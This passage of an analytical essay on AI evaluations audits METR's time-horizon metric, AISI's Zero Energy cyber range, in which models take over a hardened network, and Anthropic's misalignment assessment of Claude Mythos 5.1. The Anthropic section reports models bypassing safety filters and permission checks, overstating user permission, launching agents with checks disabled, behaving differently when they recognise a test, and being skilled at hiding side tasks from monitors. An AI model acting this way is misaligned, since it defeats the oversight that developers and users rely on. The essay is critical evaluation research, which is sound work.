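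OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1, after more tests, in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released the model with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). If it had waited for confirmation before tightening security, more than three weeks of work on Astra would have gone ahead under the weaker rules. Meanwhile, the company had begun rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

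### What no successes can rule out

To rule out a dangerous skill, a developer needs to know how much a run of failures proves. Suppose a model fails all 60 independent attempts at a hacking task, and the testers have already checked that the task works and tried hard to elicit success. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. That chance falls to 5% when

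p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

This is where the 3/n rule for rare failures comes from. Here it means the model could still succeed almost one time in 20. At that rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 99% chance of getting in at least once.

If all 60 runs used the same task, the 4.9% limit applies only to that task, just as it would apply only to one scenario reworded many times. To see how much this matters, suppose the model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, and the testers choose tasks at random.

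| Tasks | Runs per task | Share of all such tasks the model might still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 4.9% |
| 12 | 5 | 22% |
| 1 | 60 | 95% |

All three designs have 60 runs and no successes, but the last one provides almost no evidence about other tasks. Real models fall somewhere between this extreme and 60 fully independent results.

### Why the United States dropped its clinical skills test

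A test can be accurate and still not be worth using. Backhouse and colleagues include pass rates, the cost to candidates and the effect on patients in the last step of Kane's argument. Step 2 CS, which began in 2004, shows how much these factors can matter.

The exam's sponsors first planned to hold it at 45 medical schools and set the fee at $975, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination*. By the time it was eliminated, students had to travel to one of six sites and pay $1,300, according to *What the elimination of a major medical licensing exam* from the Association of American Medical Colleges. Many also paid for flights and hotels. In 2019, 95% of candidates from American and Canadian medical schools that grant MD degrees passed on their first attempt.

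At a 95% pass rate, 20 students paid a total of $26,000 in fees for each one who failed. Some who failed were probably competent but had a bad day, and others could pass on a second attempt. Keeping one unsafe doctor out of practice therefore cost more than $26,000, and the pass rate can't show whether the test kept any out.

The sponsors suspended the test in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and planned to bring back a better version within 12 to 18 months. In January 2021, USMLE (2021), the licensing program that ran it, announced that it had dropped the plan, citing its progress and rapid changes in medical education, practice and technology. Two officials said in a USMLE podcast that they couldn't make the test "appreciably better" in time. They said no single factor had decided the matter, although the pandemic, the cost and doubts about the test's value all contributed. An online version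 would have had no physical examination, and AAMC reports that it wouldn't have been much cheaper. The sponsors did not say that the scores were invalid.

Many educators wanted to keep a national test, mainly arguing that schools teach what students have to pass. *The Florida Clinical Skills Collaborative* accepts most of the complaints about the test but credits it with increasing support for clinical skills teaching. If that is right, the test partly caused the high pass rate, and skills could decline without it. Someone would have to compare students' skills before and after 2020 to find out.

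Educators also worried about who would do the testing instead. Rachel Yudkowsky of the University of Illinois told AAMC that schools are prone to "failure to fail" their own students. Step 2 CS mattered more for graduates of foreign medical schools, who make up nearly a quarter of medical residents in the US and had used it to show they were ready. They now qualify in other ways, including an English test designed for doctors. USMLE still tests some reasoning and communication in its other examinations but says these don't replace Step 2 CS.

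AI developers face both problems. They decide whether their own models have crossed the threshold, with even more money at stake than a medical school has. They may also be tempted to drop an expensive test that has never found anything, even though a test for rare dangers will usually find nothing. For example, every OpenAI model before Astra was below the Critical level. If a test costs $1 million and correctly catches one dangerous model in every 20 it checks, each catch costs $20 million. That is worth spending to prevent a disaster, but the money is wasted if the company releases the model unchanged.

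## Auditing three evaluations from task to decision

An auditor of a finished evaluation states its claim, goes through the four inferences, and looks for the one most likely to fail. The three evaluations below support very different claims, about how long a task AI can handle, whether a model can break into a company's network, and whether a model is likely to cause a catastrophe on its own initiative.

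### METR's time horizon

METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time a person needs. A model with a 50% *time horizon* of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take people two hours. The model may take much more or much less time.

METR first gives each task a length. If people have completed the task under timed conditions, METR averages their times, and otherwise a researcher estimates the length. Each model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

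odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success.

In a March 2026 note on this method, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, its top model at the time, at 11 hours and 59 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.6, and the curve then predicts these success rates:

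| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The model fails about one in five tasks that take a person an hour, so "12 hours" does not mean that it can be left unsupervised for a working day and a half.

METR's main claim is that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 was only 131 days.

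A horizon depends on measurements of both models and people. The January update improved the measurements of models. METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or models could easily exploit a loophole. It also added 73 tasks, for a total of 228.

The human times are much weaker. For the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had measured times for only 5 and estimated the rest. When it compared other estimates with measured times, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at 12 hours could plausibly take a person anywhere from 3 to 48 hours.

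These errors don't cancel out among the longest tasks. Some tasks look very long because METR overestimated them, just as some of the top scorers on a noisy examination were lucky. When METR counted every task over eight hours as exactly eight, recent models' horizons fell by 10% to 15%. METR also tried adding noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changed, and working backward to estimate the horizon without any noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR considers this very uncertain. An error in the other direction is also possible, because METR averages times only from people who finished, which could make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

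The assumed shape of the curve also affects the estimated horizon. Models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, and the formula can only fit these failures by flattening the whole curve, which tends to raise the 50% horizon of the strongest models. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one.

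METR had already found one mistake of this kind, a setting that made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting it in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried 11 other ways of fitting the results, including a curve from survival analysis that Gus Hamilton had applied to its data. To compare them, it left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted the missing results. A curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best.

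The estimate for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on such choices:

| Analysis | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 11 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 5 h 45 min |
| Standard curve, adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |

The private tasks are the 194 whose descriptions and solutions METR has not published. Leaving out the 34 public ones lowers the estimate by 40%, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed four of them in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Leaked solutions could explain this improvement, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR thinks the drop mainly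 shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

METR responds to doubts about its analysis by saying that reasonable alternatives generally give results within its confidence intervals, which are very wide. In January, for example, it put Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours and 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours and 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. METR calculates these intervals by resampling families of tasks, then tasks, then attempts, so it doesn't treat eight attempts at one task as eight different tasks.

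However, resampling can't show how the horizon would change if METR added other kinds of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and an early GPT-4's fell by 57%. METR attributes changes like these mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It also acknowledges that it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks. Someone who designs medical exams would say the test needs a blueprint. Without one, it is hard to say which "12-hour tasks" Opus 4.6 completes half the time.

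Generalization is therefore the weakest inference behind METR's own claim, particularly for long tasks. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and by January the newest models could already do all but a few. Today's models are considerably stronger than Opus 4.6, so METR would learn even less about their upper limit from the same tasks.

Using the horizon to predict how much work AI will take over relies more on extrapolation, and the evidence for that extrapolation is weaker still. The tasks cover research and software engineering, and METR calls human time a very imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. A passing score also may not mean the work is usable, since METR's study of SWE-bench Verified found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

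The horizon also has no cut score, so it can't settle a decision by itself. A company that wants to hand work to an agent usually needs far more than a 50% chance of success. The fitted curve implies a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6, but that figure is unreliable because the curve fits worst on very short tasks.

The comparison between old and new models holds up much better. The low end of Opus 4.5's interval in January was about 25 times the high end of the interval for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The March correction narrows that gap somewhat but can't close it. The evidence supports the claim that leading models in early 2026 could complete far longer tasks than leading models in 2023, at least on the kinds of software and research tasks METR uses. It also supports the claim that the best of the 2026 models completed about half of such tasks that take a person somewhere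 between several hours and a day.

### Zero Energy

A *cyber range* is a simulated network for practicing attack and defense. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described how two OpenAI models took over the hardest range the institute had built.

The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. AISI's earlier ranges each had a planted weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy did not. AISI told the models to take administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no further guidance.

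| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The "five hours" in Constantin's headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run took about three times as long.

AISI concludes that the models can take over a more secure network without human help, using routes that nobody placed there for them. It also concludes that the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

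The scoring is unusually sound because a model either gains control of the target or doesn't, so nobody has to judge the quality of its work. A model also can't succeed by recognizing a planted puzzle. But without a planted route, nobody knows beforehand that the task is possible, which makes failures harder to interpret. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, its failures might have meant that the network was impossible to break into. The other two models succeeded, so Sol's failures are better evidence that it lacks the skill, at least with the budget and scaffold AISI gave it.

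A setup error weakens one part of the claim. It let a model reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside of the network, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The runs therefore can't show whether the models would have completed that first stage, but they do show what the models could do once they had this access. If the same error was present when AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it was not enough on its own to make the task easy.

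Repeated success shows that the ability is dependable on this network. The earlier calculation for repeated failures also works for repeated successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate there is probably at least 78% (0.05^(1/12)), if the runs were independent. For GPT-6 Astra, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 76%, but only for runs that finish.

None of this shows how many other networks the models could take over. Suppose AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all similar company networks, and each model either always succeeds or always fails on a given network. Twelve successes on one network would then count as a single success, and the models might still be able to take over as few as 5% of such networks. Succeeding on five out of five random networks would raise that lower limit to 55%, and twenty out of twenty to 86%. AISI didn't pick the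 network at random, so even the 5% is only an illustration.

The differences between Zero Energy and real networks make extrapolation harder still. Some made the models' job easier:

- The range had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts.
- AISI had to turn off some of Windows' built-in security features because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

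Other differences may have made it harder. The network had no real users to make mistakes and none of the old, forgotten systems that build up in real organizations. It was also small and used no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual today. AISI adds that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. Nobody can tell from this range whether the models would succeed more or less often against real companies.

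A second evaluation gives some reason to think that defenders would matter. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber skills, found that GPT-6 Astra passed all its tasks on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, or avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Zero Energy hardly tested that skill, because nobody was watching for the attack. Irregular also found that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This need not contradict AISI, since the two organizations used different targets and may mean different things by "hardened". But it is a good reason not to assume that a model that can take over one hardened network can take over others.

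Results from one network can still support a Critical rating, because the rating depends on what a model can do, not how often it would succeed. One way to meet OpenAI's definition is to exploit unknown flaws in many real systems, which a test on a single simulated network can't show. Another is to carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, and Zero Energy comes close to testing that. AISI reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which no model had done on its earlier ranges. A skeptic could object that a simulated network with no defenders isn't a hardened target in OpenAI's sense.

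The rating also isn't based on this test alone, since OpenAI had confirmed it for GPT-6 Astra on September 1, three months before AISI published its results.

The decision to require strong safeguards is easier to defend than any estimate of how often attacks would succeed. If the models could take over only one network in 20 and each attempt cost $168, an attacker would spend about $3,400 per success, which many criminals could afford. A developer therefore doesn't need to know whether the true rate is 5% or 80% before it acts. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results can't show how dangerous the released products are. Testers would have to measure how often attackers can get past the safeguards to learn that.

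AISI had made a much narrower claim after Mythos Preview completed an easier range in April. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained network access, but couldn't say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A similar claim for Zero Energy would be that, with safeguards off and some internal access, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably take over at least one small, well-secured network with no active defenders. Generalization is the weakest inference behind any broader claim, and AISI could strengthen it most by building several different networks, some with active defenders, and running each model a few times on every network.

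### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1

A claim that a model is unlikely to do serious harm on its own initiative has to rest mostly on things that didn't happen.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, makes a claim of this kind. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and limits Mythos to vetted users. The card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* as "low". Misalignment here means that the model acts on goals or tendencies its developers didn't intend.

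Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the reasoning behind the rating and covers the previous model, Mythos 5. It sets out eight numbered claims, the evidence for each, and a list of limitations, which is close to what Kane asked test developers to write. One claim is that the model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere and that Anthropic has not noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, a review of how it trained these particular models, and tests of their behavior. It describes each of these as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

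Four moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a blind spot. Suppose someone initially estimates a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each piece of evidence cuts the odds to a third. If the four pieces are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 324, or a chance of about 0.3%. If all four would miss the same kind of misalignment, they count as one piece of evidence, and the chance is still about 8%. If models behave well whenever they recognize a test, results could be misleading both for the current model and for earlier models, so those two kinds of evidence are probably not independent.

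The behavioral tests consist mainly of an automated audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, reports that Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview used 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios written by people. In each session, an AI investigator writes the instructions, plays the user, makes up the results of the target model's tool calls, and can go back and try a different approach. A separate model then scores the target on about 30 qualities, including safety and honesty.

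On this audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to believe users who claimed without proof to have permission. It was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task.

*Scoring.* An audit that uses a judging model has the problem with rare behavior described earlier. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of good sessions, it would flag 23 out of 2,300, possibly more than the number of sessions with real misconduct. Such errors matter less for comparing models if the judge treats every model alike. Still, a "slight" difference between two models could come from the judge.

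*Generalization.* This design is much better than rewording one scenario hundreds of times. If a model misbehaved in none of 1,150 unrelated scenarios, it would probably misbehave reliably in no more than about 0.3% of scenarios of the same kind. That limit applies only to the kinds of situation the scenarios' writers thought of, so the test could easily miss a severe failure that needs an unusual combination of circumstances.

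*Extrapolation.* Anthropic also monitored Mythos 5.1 while its staff used it for real work. In rare cases, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. More rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These problems appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and in each case the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. Monitoring found no sandbagging, openly malicious acts or long-term deception.

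A rate per response can make a problem sound rarer than it is. If an agent produces 200 responses per task, a rate of 0.01% per response would mean that up to 2% of tasks include such an incident. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Opus 5 gave the same "fewer than 0.01%", so this figure can't show which of the two models behaves better at work.

The monitoring could also miss the behavior that matters most. Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection and at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Finding no deception is less reassuring when a model is good at concealment, though this ability doesn't mean that the model hides anything.

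Awareness of being tested is the weakest part of the argument. By Anthropic's measure, it affected Mythos 5.1's choices in 35% of audit transcripts. Cheema explains that this figure excludes transcripts in which the signs of awareness were weak or unrelated to what the model did.

On average, this can't hide much. If Mythos 5.1 misbehaved only outside those 35%, its rate of misconduct there would be 1/0.65, or about 1.5 times the overall rate. The average could still be misleading if recognition is concentrated in certain scenarios. Suppose the model recognizes nearly every scenario in which it could do catastrophic damage, because such scenarios look artificial, and seldom recognizes ordinary office work. The audit would then contain almost no evidence about catastrophes, despite having plenty about office work. Anthropic could check this by publishing the awareness rate for each kind of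 scenario. Its Risk Report lists the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

*Decision.* The audit scores did not determine the risk rating. Anthropic had rated the risk from Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5, as "very low". Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on the audit, yet its rating was one step worse. Anthropic says it had become less certain after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behavior during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic was right to let incidents outweigh a favorable score, but the worse rating also suggests the audit can miss behavior serious enough to change the rating.

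Another result shows why developers should decide in advance what they will do with a bad score. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but simulated targets would have been just as unrealistic if the model had scored low. A developer that questions its test only after a worrying result will tend to underestimate the danger.

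The same problem affects newer models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and kept its rating of misalignment risk at "low", although the share of transcripts showing awareness of the test had risen to 43%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with that rating. But he objects that Anthropic's judgments about risk come down to "vibes". The company collects a lot of data, the numbers rise a little with each model, and it then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but he wants to know what result on the biological tests would have changed the outcome.

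He also disputes one of the decisions. A few days before the release, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Research can speed up without progress speeding up by the same factor, so the estimate doesn't prove that Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold. But the estimate is close enough to a doubling that readers need to see how the company reached its decision.

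In the situations Anthropic tested, Mythos 5.1 misbehaved less than Mythos 5 and slightly more than Opus 5. In monitored work inside the company, detected attempts to get around safeguards were rare and seemed aimed at completing the user's task. The broader claim that catastrophic risk is low may be correct, but it depends on assumptions about what the model would do in high-stakes situations when it doesn't suspect a test. Neither the audit nor the monitoring can check those assumptions directly.

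### The three evaluations compared

| | METR's time horizon | Zero Energy | Safety assessment of Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Opus 4.6 can do half of the tasks that take people 12 hours | Two models can take over a hardened network without help, which supports a "Critical" rating | The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low |
| Scoring | Clear pass or fail, but METR estimated the length of most long tasks | Clear goal, but a setup error let the models skip a stage | A judging model scores about 30 qualities |
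| Generalization | 228 tasks, none over 30 hours, with no strict rule for choosing them | One network | Many written scenarios, limited to what their authors imagined |
| Extrapolation | Human time is a rough guide to difficulty for a model | No active defenders and no real users | Awareness of the test affected choices in 35% of transcripts |
| Decision | No cut score | Justifies strong safeguards, but doesn't test them | The company's judgment, which incidents changed more than audit scores did |
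| Weakest inference | Generalization to other long tasks | Generalization to other networks | Extrapolation to high-stakes situations that don't look like tests |
| Strongest claim the evidence supports | Leading models in early 2026 could do far longer software and research tasks than those of 2023 | With safeguards off and some internal access, both models can dependably take over at least one small, undefended but well-secured network | The model misbehaved less than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests, and detected incidents at work were rare |
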